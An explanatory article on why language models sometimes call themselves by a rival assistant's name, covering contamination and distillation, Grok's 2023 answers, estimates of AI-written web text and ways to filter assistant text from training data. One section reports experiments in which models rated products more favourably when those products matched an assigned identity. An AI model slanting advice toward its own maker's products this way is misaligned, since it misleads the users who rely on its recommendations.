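# Filtering Other Assistants' Text from Training Data to Prevent Borrowed Identities

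## How a model comes to claim another company's name

A large language model produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. Companies turn these models into named chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Some assistants give the wrong name. One of Moonshot's Kimi models identifies itself as Claude, and a DeepSeek model identifies itself as ChatGPT. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, a 2026 survey of 190 models, found that more than half gave a name other than their own at least once.

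A model has a *borrowed identity* if it presents itself as an assistant made by a different developer, and each answer in which it does so is a *false identity claim*. One cause of borrowed identities is training data that contains *assistant text*, meaning any text written by a chatbot. Developers can filter this text out, and they can also teach a model its own name. How well filtering works depends on how the model came to use the wrong name.

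### Grok from 2023 to 2026

xAI released Grok to selected users of the social network X in November 2023. A few weeks later one of them asked it to modify some malware. Grok declined, the Daily Dot reported, because the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Another user wanted to report a redundant answer, and Grok sent him to OpenAI's support address.

Some users suspected that xAI had built Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, denied this in a statement printed in The Hindu. He wrote that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had "accidentally picked up some of them" while training Grok on a large amount of web data. He said the problem was very rare and had come as a huge surprise, and he promised that later versions would not have it.

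Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, but it came from the accused company and included no figures. More evidence came over two years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On April 30, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk on the witness stand about *distillation*, training one model on outputs deliberately collected from another. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, Musk first answered that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that for a yes, Musk said, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) treated the answer as an admission and perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

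When Musk said "partly," he gave no date and named no version of Grok, so he didn't contradict Babuschkin's account of the 2023 answers. His statement does make it less likely that xAI picked up OpenAI's text only by accident. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarizes reporting by The Information that xAI also trained a coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic revoked xAI's official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service.

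### Contamination and distillation

The two explanations for Grok describe two routes by which one assistant's text reaches another model. In *contamination*, a developer gathers text for another purpose, usually by scraping the web, and the text happens to include chatbot answers. In *distillation*, the developer deliberately collects answers by sending prompts to a stronger model, then trains on them. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026) notes that smaller companies often do this to save time and money.

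Chatbot answers make up a small share of web data. They are scattered among forum posts, articles and pasted screenshots, often without a label, so a developer who wants to keep another company's name out must first find them. Distilled data consists almost entirely of assistant replies, the form of text the new model will learn to produce, but the distiller knows where every line came from and can delete the name before training. A distilled model therefore need not claim a false identity, and a set of coding answers may contain few self-introductions ("I am Claude") to begin with.

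Many cases fall between these routes. Developers often fine-tune on public collections of conversations in which other models wrote much of the text. A company that downloads such a collection may train on ChatGPT's answers without ever querying ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a paper on what it terms identity confusion, describes a related dispute about the Chinese company iFlytek, whose model appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied any copying and blamed a common dataset.

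An app may also give another company's name for a reason unrelated to training data: it may be running that company's model. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Musk had announced that Grok Bot, an agent app launched in August, would hand tasks to whichever model does them best, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If Claude handles a request in that app and calls itself Claude, it names the model correctly, even though the product is called Grok Bot. An odd answer from an app is therefore evidence about a model's training only if one knows which model produced it.

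### The stages at which text gets in

Developers build an assistant in stages, and assistant text can enter at each of them.

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next *token*, a piece of text about the size of a word. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced this process in OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's intermediate stages. OLMo 2's pretraining ran to four trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

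*Midtraining* is a newer stage, and developers use the word loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining, the later training that fits a model to its task. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining. The data leans toward code, mathematics and texts in the form of instructions and answers, with some general web text. A model can therefore see chat-like text before developers begin training it as an assistant.

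In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training the model with the same algorithm, but on example conversations in which a user asks and an assistant answers well. OLMo 2's fine-tuning set held about 0.65 billion tokens, roughly one for every 6,000 in pretraining. The model acquires its *persona* from these examples. The persona is the character the model presents, including its name, manner, values and habits. The developer then usually adjusts the model in further rounds toward answers that human or automatic graders prefer.

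The *system prompt* is a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It is not part of training, but it often states the model's name. ChatGPT's has begun with "You are ChatGPT". Programmers who use the same model through an API (an interface for software) don't get this line unless they write it themselves. This is why a model can give the right name on its maker's website and a wrong one elsewhere.

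A system prompt can tell a model to use the identity it learned in training, but this works only if training gave it one. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, searched the web, and answered "MechaHitler", from a viral meme about an earlier episode. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "represent the identity you already know" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

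### From "Who are you?" to a name

A model makes a false identity claim through ordinary next-token prediction. When a user types "Who are you?", the chat software wraps the question in markers that show whose turn it is, puts any system prompt in front, and ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one and appends it, and the model computes again. After a few rounds the text reads "I am", and the next token will be a name or the start of one.

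Training determines which name is likely. At every position in the training text, it penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. For a given kind of context *c*, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data:

P(name | *c*) = (passages of kind *c* that continue with that name) ÷ (all passages of kind *c*)

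Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contains 1,000 passages in which an assistant is asked who it is and gives a name. The name is ChatGPT in 800 of them, Claude in 150 and Grok in 50. A model that has learned these frequencies will say "ChatGPT" 80 percent of the time. If a filter removes 90 percent of the ChatGPT passages, 280 passages remain, of which 80 say ChatGPT, 150 Claude and 50 Grok. The most likely answer is now Claude, at 54 percent, while Grok rises only to 18 percent. Filtering out one competitor's name therefore makes the model more likely to give another's. A new assistant's own name won't appear in any of these passages, because it isn't on the web yet when the developer collects the data.

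A real network generalizes from similar contexts instead of keeping such a tally, and examples that come late in training can outweigh far more numerous early ones. But the arithmetic still matches the real cases in two ways. First, the software draws at random from the probabilities, so a wrong name with a small share appears occasionally, which fits Babuschkin's "very rare". Second, the wording of the question is part of the context, so it affects the probabilities. When researchers asked "Which version of Claude are you?", OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both replied that they were Claude 2.0.

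In a 2025 lecture, published in edited form as *How LLMs Work*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy discussed Falcon-7B-instruct, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which replied that OpenAI had built it based on GPT-3. Karpathy argued that this didn't prove Falcon's makers had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, as many people would assume. In his account, fine-tuning had taught Falcon to act as a helpful assistant but not how to identify itself, so it gave its best statistical guess, based on internet data in which ChatGPT is the most discussed assistant. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?* describes a period after ChatGPT's release when virtually any model trained to be an assistant would name OpenAI as its maker. As more assistants appeared in web data, the guesses became more varied and began to depend on context. For example, a conversation in Chinese makes "DeepSeek"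 more likely.

Šekrst's measurements complicate the account of the web's role. In a study of what models say about their own consciousness, she counted the phrase "as an AI language model", a typical piece of *AI boilerplate*, the stock sentences of chatbots. In Dolma, a web-based corpus similar to the one behind OLMo 2, the phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 700 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. In the fine-tuning data, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. The small curated set contains more than twice as many instances as the whole web corpus.

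The models' behavior shows the same pattern. Šekrst had the base model continue a range of prompts and compared how often the result spoke *about* an AI with how often it spoke *as* one. For every 100 continuations that spoke about an AI, the finished base model produced about six that spoke as one. After fine-tuning and the later rounds of training, the figure was 195. Base models mostly write about chatbots in the third person, and fine-tuning makes the first person the default. This default depends on the format, since the tuned models largely went back to behaving like base models when Šekrst left out the turn markers.

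These are small models, of at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the finding concerns disclaimers rather than names. Still, it suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning play different roles. Pretraining supplies the association between "AI assistant" and "ChatGPT", from news stories and discussions as much as from copied answers. Fine-tuning puts the model in a role where it must say "I am" something. If the fine-tuning data contains the model's own name there, that name has a strong advantage. If the data gives no name, the model falls back on the association from the web, as seems to have happened with Falcon. If the data includes another assistant's chat logs with their self-introductions intact, a rival's name appears where the model learns to introduce itself, which is where it does the most harm. Filtering only the web text would leave those self-introductions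 in the fine-tuning data, and even deleting every copied chatbot answer from the web text would leave millions of human-written sentences about ChatGPT.

### What a wrong name does

The Grok incident shows the most obvious harm. A user who is refused learns the wrong company's rules and may look for an appeal where none exists. A user with a complaint writes to support staff who cannot see the conversation or change the product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* adds that a mistaken identity can undermine users' confidence in the model. A false claim also exposes the developer to suspicion of theft, which xAI faced within days, whether or not any distillation took place.

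A less obvious effect is on the advice a model gives. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models to see whether a model favors whatever it takes itself to be. Some models give no firm answer about who they are when reached through the API without a system prompt. The researchers used this to assign a true or false identity with one added line, keeping everything else unchanged.

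In one experiment, the researchers posed as a hospital representative considering a medical chatbot for use in treatment decisions. They mentioned which companies' models powered the chatbot and a competing product. The tested model then answered four questions about safety on a seven-point scale, and the team repeated this 240 times per condition. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot an average of 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. Across all scenarios of this type, which also covered security software and job applicants who had praised one model or the other, the answers favored the option that matched the assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. In a partial rerun, an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed that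 figure.

The shifts were half a point or less, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other model in these scenarios, showed them less consistently than GPT-4o. Both models are also well behind current ones. More importantly, Lehr and colleagues set the false identity with an explicit instruction, whereas a borrowed identity comes from training data and may appear in only one answer in a hundred. These experiments did not test whether a model that merely tends to call itself Claude also favors Anthropic's products. If it does, a company that trained on a rival's text could end up selling an assistant that recommends the rival's products.

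## What has to be found, and how much of it the web holds

Chatbots have written a great deal of text on the web, and most of it never mentions a chatbot's name. A developer who wants to prevent borrowed identities must therefore decide what to look for before building a filter. The table sorts assistant text by how directly it conveys an identity, starting with the most direct. The examples are invented.

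| Assistant text | Example | Visibility to a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction | "Hi! I'm ChatGPT, a language model created by OpenAI." | High: a known name follows "I'm" |
| Refusal citing a company's rules | "I can't write that, because Anthropic's usage policy doesn't allow it." | Fairly high: a company name stands near "policy" |
| Nameless disclaimer | "As an AI language model, I don't have a favorite season." | High for stock wording, low for paraphrases |
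| Copied or shared chat | A forum post that begins "Here's what the bot said about my boiler", then six pasted paragraphs | Mixed: depends on whether labels or links survive |
| Unlabelled article | "Choosing the right dishwasher can transform your kitchen routine." | Very low: no single phrase gives it away |

Self-introductions do the most direct damage. A search for them will also match some human writing, such as a news story that quotes a chatbot's greeting. That mistake does little harm here, because the quotation also shows an assistant calling itself ChatGPT.

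A refusal can suggest which assistant wrote it without containing the words "I am". When Grok declined to modify malware in 2023, it cited OpenAI's policy without giving a name, so a filter that looked only for self-introductions would have kept that answer. Searching for "OpenAI" near "policy" would find it, but would also match many news articles about OpenAI's policies.

Disclaimers that don't name the assistant show that the speaker is an AI but not which one, so a model trained on them may still have to guess its own name, as Falcon seems to have done. The stock phrase is easy to search for, but catching a variant like "I'm just a program, so I can't taste soup" takes a longer list of phrases or a *classifier*, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category.

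A single copied chat can contain all of the above, such as an introduction, a refusal and twenty plain answers about boilers. The assistant's name often appears outside its answers, in the page title or in a label such as "ChatGPT said". A filter that removes only the sentences where the assistant introduces itself may therefore leave a page that still attributes every reply to ChatGPT.

Unlabelled articles rarely contain the chatbot's name, because a chatbot asked to write about dishwashers, for example, has no reason to introduce itself. To find such an article, a developer needs a detector that judges word choice and sentence structure as a whole, and detectors make many mistakes on single pages.

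### The FineWeb phrase count

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* contains an early public measurement of chatbot text in web data. The report describes how the company built an open pretraining dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month. While testing filters, the team noticed that some snapshots produced better models than others. They trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, and the models trained on the last few did well. The team wondered whether chatbot text was part of the reason.

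They knew of no foolproof way to detect chatbot text, so they measured how often seven expressions common in ChatGPT's writing appeared in each crawl: "delve", "dive into", "intertwined", "rich tapestry", "certainly!", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". If the amount of chatbot text had not changed, these frequencies should have stayed about the same. They held steady until crawl 2023-14, from the spring after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

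Hugging Face warned that a text with one of these phrases need not come from ChatGPT, and that many ChatGPT texts contain none of them. The curve therefore shows that something changed in 2023, but it doesn't give an estimate of how much AI text there was. It is even weaker evidence about identity, because only one of the seven expressions, "as a large language model", refers to the speaker, and none names a company. "Certainly!" may point to pasted chat replies, since chatbots often open with it, but the other five could just as easily appear in an ordinary article.

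A phrase list also goes out of date. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 26 a year later, and was still 26 two years after that. During those last two years, the frequency of em dashes, another habit of chatbots, rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that the growth in AI writing stopped in 2024.

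The *FineWeb* report also bears on whether to keep recent crawls. Some researchers fear that training on other models' output makes models worse. The team concluded that chatbot text did not seem to drastically harm the latest crawls and might even help, though they cautioned that this may not hold for much larger training runs. This weakens one argument for discarding everything after 2022, but it doesn't address the concern about borrowed identities, because the team judged the models by benchmark scores. *The FineWeb Datasets*, the accompanying paper (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), lists eight benchmarks, all of which test knowledge or reasoning, so a model could score well on every one and still call itself ChatGPT.

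### How much of the web chatbots write

Since 2025, several teams have used detectors to estimate what share of web text is AI-generated. Their estimates range from 10 to 50 percent.

The highest estimate is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which Graphite, a search marketing agency, published in May 2026. It repeats a study described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), in which Graphite ran 65,000 pages from Common Crawl through one detector, Surfer, and found roughly equal numbers of AI and human articles. The new version used 55,400 pages and averaged the results of three other detectors, which lowered the estimates by 3.3 percentage points. It included only English articles and list-style articles of at least 100 words that had a publication date and a code tag marking them as articles. An article counted as AI-generated if AI had written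 most of it. Each detector wrongly flagged under 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle chatbot drafts that a person has rewritten.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest stored copy of each page. They ran the longest paragraph of every English page through Pangram, a commercial detector, and counted AI-assisted text together with fully AI-generated text.

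Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and scored them from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with a free version of the Pangram detector. They counted pages that scored 0.2 or higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same free detector and a second one on 5.1 million pages in all languages, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They ran the detectors on crawls from before 2022, when practically every flag had to be false, to estimate how often they flag human writing.

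In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole sites. They scored 15 pages from each of 117,069 English sites and counted a site only if most of its prose was machine-generated. They call their result a lower bound because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | January–March 2026 | 50% |
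| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, AI-written or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 33% |
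| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. A crawl contains whatever is online that month, including pages from 2009. When Bestvater and colleagues set aside the older pages, the share they found rose from 10 to 35 percent. The second figure comes from a small, non-random subset of pages, since only 10 to 15 percent have a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology page.

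Age also explains an apparent conflict over the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed at about half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6. These findings can both be true because, if half of all new pages are AI-written, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising toward half as new pages are added.

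The AI share also varies by kind of page. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 29.5 percent on .com addresses and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. The estimate for non-English pages was 17 percent, about half the English figure. Article tags exist largely for search engines, so a sample limited to pages that have them probably leans toward commercial publishers, who have the most to gain from cheap text.

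One gap remains. For English pages of any age in the summer of 2026, one team reports 10 percent and the other 33, from the same archive and partly with the same detector. The correction for detector errors accounts for only some of this. In its simplest form it is

true share = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

where *f* is the share of pages that the detector flags, *a* the share of human pages that it flags wrongly, and *s* the share of AI pages that it catches. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10 percent, with false alarms of about 1 percent. On one benchmark of fully AI-written English text, Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram model caught 72 percent. Those values give (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 percent. To arrive at 33 percent, the detector would have to miss more than 70 percent of the AI pages.

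Other choices probably contribute. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Those pages and unreadable ones together make up 42 percent of the archive. The Pew Research Center mentions no such cutoff. Visokay and colleagues also stripped out menus before running the detectors, whereas the Pew team used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which Penedo and colleagues found contained too much menu text. Visokay and colleagues also set the detector to flag pages more readily, and it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. Nobody has run both procedures on the same pages. For now, the best estimate is that AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English web pages by mid-2026.

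### Shared conversations in search results

Publicly shared chats are far rarer than AI-written articles, but in them an assistant talks as itself. Most chatbots have a share button that puts a copy of a conversation at its own web address. The user means to send the link to one person, but if a search engine finds the address, anyone can read the chat.

This happened to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Users who shared a chat could tick a box to let search engines list it, and many did so without understanding the consequences. OpenAI withdrew the option, calling it "a short-lived experiment" in a statement printed by Search Engine Land. The known number of chats grew as people looked harder. Nolan's *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (2025) put it at over 4,500. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to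 erase them* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed some 50,000 from view. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, one researcher had already scraped about 100,000. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) then found 110,000 in the Internet Archive, where deleting a search result has no effect. These sets presumably overlap, so adding them would count many chats more than once.

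Grok's leak was larger. Nolan reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. xAI's share button automatically published each link on Grok's website, without the warning that OpenAI had given. In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of Claude conversations (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats, but that shared chats are public and others may archive them.

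These reports are about privacy. They don't include counts of how often the chatbots gave their names, and they don't establish that any developer trained on the chats. A page in Google's index may not be in Common Crawl. He and Govindan point out that Common Crawl does not load pages in a browser, so it stores little text from pages that assemble their content in the browser. If shared chats work that way, Common Crawl's copies may be nearly empty. However, some large developers run their own crawlers, and a researcher's scraped collection can circulate as a dataset.

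### Counting names and counting articles

If all 370,000 Grok chats ended up in one crawl, they would make up about one page in 7,400, since Visokay and colleagues count 2.74 billion pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot. That share is negligible next to the quarter of pages that AI wrote or edited, but the chats could still have more influence on the name a model gives itself.

A model's answer to "Who are you?" depends mainly on passages in which an assistant gives its name. In a hypothetical crawl of one million pages, AI wrote 240,000 pages, and 50 pages contain a self-introduction, 40 by ChatGPT and 10 by Claude. ChatGPT's share of the introductions is therefore 80 percent. That share stays the same if the number of AI-written articles doubles and the new ones contain no introductions, or if a filter deletes every AI-written article but spares the 50 pages. A filter that deletes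 only those 50 pages removes every introduction and 0.005 percent of the crawl.

The few counts available suggest that explicit chatbot language is about this rare, or rarer. If a page averages 1,000 tokens, the 700 or so disclaimers Šekrst counted in Dolma come to one in 3.7 million pages. Dolma is older than the 2026 crawls, and its makers had filtered it for quality, so the figure for the raw web today may be much higher. Nobody in the studies above counted self-introductions, but even a modest number of chats could add many compared with 700 disclaimers. If only one in a hundred of the leaked Grok conversations contained "I'm Grok", they would add 3,700 introductions.

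AI-written articles can still affect a model in other ways. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme case, future models will write less like people and more like earlier models. A developer who wants to prevent that has to filter out the articles themselves, and would lose a good deal of human writing too. The free Pangram model flagged as AI-written 28.5 percent of the pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, though people had written practically all of them.

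## Filtering web text before pretraining

A pretraining corpus begins as billions of crawled pages, which developers run through a series of filters before training. At that scale, which methods are practical depends largely on how much compute they use per page. The methods that use the least don't process the text, while those that use the most run a language model on every page.

### Leaving out recent crawls

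The simplest filter is a cutoff date. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so a crawl from before that day contains none of its answers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes such a cutoff for DCLM, an open collection of web text for comparing filtering methods. DCLM uses Common Crawl's archives from 2013 through 2022 and excludes later ones, partly to avoid text written by language models and partly to save some data for future use.

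A date cutoff removes every kind of assistant text in every language, including the unlabelled articles that other filters rarely find. Older language models had written some web pages before the cutoff, but apparently very few. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 detector on 20,100 pages from crawls before 2022, and it flagged two. A cutoff also removes human-written articles about ChatGPT, from which a model can learn to associate "AI assistant" with that name. The other methods keep most of those articles.

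A model trained this way in late 2026 would lack everything people had written on the web in the previous four years, including news, research and software documentation. Its developer could add newer material from selected sources, but would then have to filter that material another way. The gap may be acceptable in a research dataset, but it is hard to imagine a company accepting it for a commercial assistant.

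### Blocking domains

Developers already compare page addresses with blocklists, mainly to keep out adult content. In the web data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this step removed about 1 percent of the pool. Adding the addresses of shared chatbot conversations would take almost no effort and would remove the pages on which an assistant is most likely to introduce itself. The blocklist would still miss conversations that users paste into forums, because those pages have the forum's address.

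Blocking AI-written sites in general is much harder because there are so many. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by how well other sites link to them. The two least-linked groups contain 99 percent of all domains, including sites for hair salons and roofing contractors and personal sites, and account for about 79 percent of the growth in AI text since 2021, so blocking a few hundred sites would have little effect. Blocking the best-linked platforms would be worse, since AI wrote or edited only 11.6 percent of their pages and the block would also discard the other 88 percent.

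### Phrase rules

A *phrase rule* flags text that contains a listed string or pattern. Web pipelines already use such rules to remove other kinds of boilerplate. The Olmo 3 team removed lines with phrases like "items in cart". The filters for C4, an early web dataset, dropped lines that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy. Penedo and colleagues found that each of these two rules removed less than 0.5 percent of the text. Adding "as an AI language model" to such a list takes one line of code and no graphics processors.

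Filtering by name is harder because several assistants share their names with people or things. The table applies three rules to eight invented sentences, five of which come from a chatbot.

- The **name rule** looks for "ChatGPT", "Claude", "Gemini" or "Grok" anywhere in the sentence.
- The **first-person rule** looks for "I'm" or "I am" with one of those names in the next two words, or for "as an AI language model".
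- The **combined rule** accepts any of four patterns: "I'm", "I am" or the Chinese 我是 directly before an assistant's name, with an AI company's name in the same sentence; the stock disclaimer; an assistant's name followed by "said:" at the start of a line; or "I can't" with an AI company's name and "policies".

| Sentence | From a chatbot? | Name rule | First-person rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
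| "Hi! I'm ChatGPT, a language model made by OpenAI." | Yes | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| "I'm Claude, and I have taught piano in Lyon since 1998." | No | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| "I'm a Gemini, so I changed my mind twice." | No | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| "'I am ChatGPT, and I cannot vote,' the chatbot told our reporter." | No, a news report | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| "我是ChatGPT，由OpenAI训练。" ("I am ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI.") | Yes | Flags | Passes | Flags |
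| "As an AI language model, I can't taste soup." | Yes | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "I can't help with that, because it goes against Anthropic's policies." | Yes | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| "ChatGPT said: Bleed the radiators first." | Yes | Flags | Passes | Flags |

The name rule flags six sentences, three of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are real targets, is therefore 50 percent. It finds three of the five chatbot sentences, so its *recall*, the share of real targets that it flags, is 60 percent. The first-person rule scores 40 percent on both. People named Claude also introduce themselves with "I'm Claude", so the rule is less specific than it looks.

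The combined rule gets all eight sentences right, but this is weak evidence that it works, because its patterns were written for those sentences. It would miss "I'm Claude. How can I help?", which names no company, and would wrongly flag "I'm Claude, and I sell Google ads in Lyon." A developer has to measure precision and recall on pages that nobody looked at while writing the rule.

In Python, a pattern that requires a word boundary before "ChatGPT" fails on the Chinese sentence, because Python counts Chinese characters as letters and so finds no boundary there. Identity rules should also run before other filters, which can remove the text those rules look for. He, Govindan and colleagues describe a C4 filter that deletes every line that does not end in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. If "ChatGPT said:" stands on a line of its own, this filter removes the label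 but keeps the answer below it, so a phrase rule that runs afterwards has no label to find.

A list of phrases that identifies one chatbot's text may fail on another's. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examined a benchmark of AI-written text for leftover chatbot phrases. The researchers read a sample, turned the phrases they found into search patterns, and counted matches. One pattern occurred in 94.7 percent of the texts by the benchmark's version of Claude, while ChatGPT's texts contained very few such phrases. The patterns also produced false matches, which the researchers had to check separately when they cleaned the data.

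### Classifiers and language models as judges

A classifier can combine many weak signals, so it has a better chance of catching paraphrases like "I'm just a program". Of the common types, fastText needs the least compute. It averages learned values for a page's words and, optionally, its word pairs, then computes a probability from that average. This makes it fast, but it mostly ignores word order. A one-line self-introduction has little effect on the average of a long page, so a developer looking for pasted chats should score passages separately.

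BERT-type models process each word in its context, so they can in principle tell the piano teacher from the assistant, but they are much slower than fastText models. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) measured both types while filtering Turkish web text for quality. Its BERT classifier processed about 96.5 documents a second, which was too slow for the full corpus, so the team trained a fastText model on about 480,000 of the classifier's decisions. The fastText model processed about 8,880 documents a second and matched the BERT classifier's decisions on 94.4 percent of documents in a batch not used to train the BERT classifier.

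The most flexible filter is a large language model with written instructions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) includes a prompt that its researchers used to find model-written user messages in which the model had slipped into its own voice. The prompt instructs the judge model to flag AI self-descriptions and reasoning about whether to comply, to ignore anything the user would have written, and to quote the text it flags. The prompt would need only small changes to work on web pages, and the quotes would let a person check each decision quickly.

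*DataComp-LM* tested Mistral-7B-Instruct as a judge of general page quality. The team gave it the first 1,024 tokens of each page, asked whether the page was suitable for training, and used the probability of "yes" as the page's score. A model trained on the selected pages averaged 28.6 on the team's core benchmarks, against 30.2 with a fastText filter, and the team didn't test the judge at a larger scale because of its cost. A judge might still do well at the narrower task of spotting chatbot text, but with the same 1,024-token limit it would miss a chat pasted near the end of a long page.

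A practical compromise is to label a sample with a large model, then train a smaller classifier on those labels and use it on the rest of the text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used this method to identify low-quality lines in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb.

The next table converts measured speeds into the time that one such setup would need to process 10 billion documents. The last two rows cover general detectors of AI-written text, which Visokay and colleagues timed. The two teams used different hardware and documents, so only the large differences are informative.

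| Method | Documents per second | Time for 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 8,880 | 13 days |
| BERT | 96.5 | 3.3 years |
| Open Pangram detector | 30.1 | 10.5 years |
| Binoculars detector | 10.6 | 30 years |

Developers can divide the work among many machines, but they still pay for all of it.

### Chaining the stages

When filters are chained, one that uses little compute can clear most pages, leaving only the rest for one that uses more. In the best-documented example, though on a different subject, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed biology relevant to bioweapons from pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the result.

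Their first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build it, they had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, then check whether each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences came from those papers rather than from general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, which made up 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set.

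In the second stage, a ModernBERT-Large classifier processed the remaining 8.42 percent. The team trained it on about 198,000 examples. The unwanted papers all had the same academic style, so the team used a language model to rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier split long documents into chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

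The removal rate depends heavily on that threshold. The figures below cover the main pretraining data and the smaller, more specialized set the team used in a final training phase.

| Filter | Removed from pretraining data | Removed from final-phase data |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

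At the low threshold, the classifier rejected any document it gave at least a 1 percent probability of being unwanted. It still cleared almost half of what the blocklist had flagged in the final-phase data. The blocklist had a recall of about 98 percent and a precision of 44 to 58 percent, depending on the test set. More than a third of the documents in those sets were unwanted, so precision on ordinary web pages is probably far lower.

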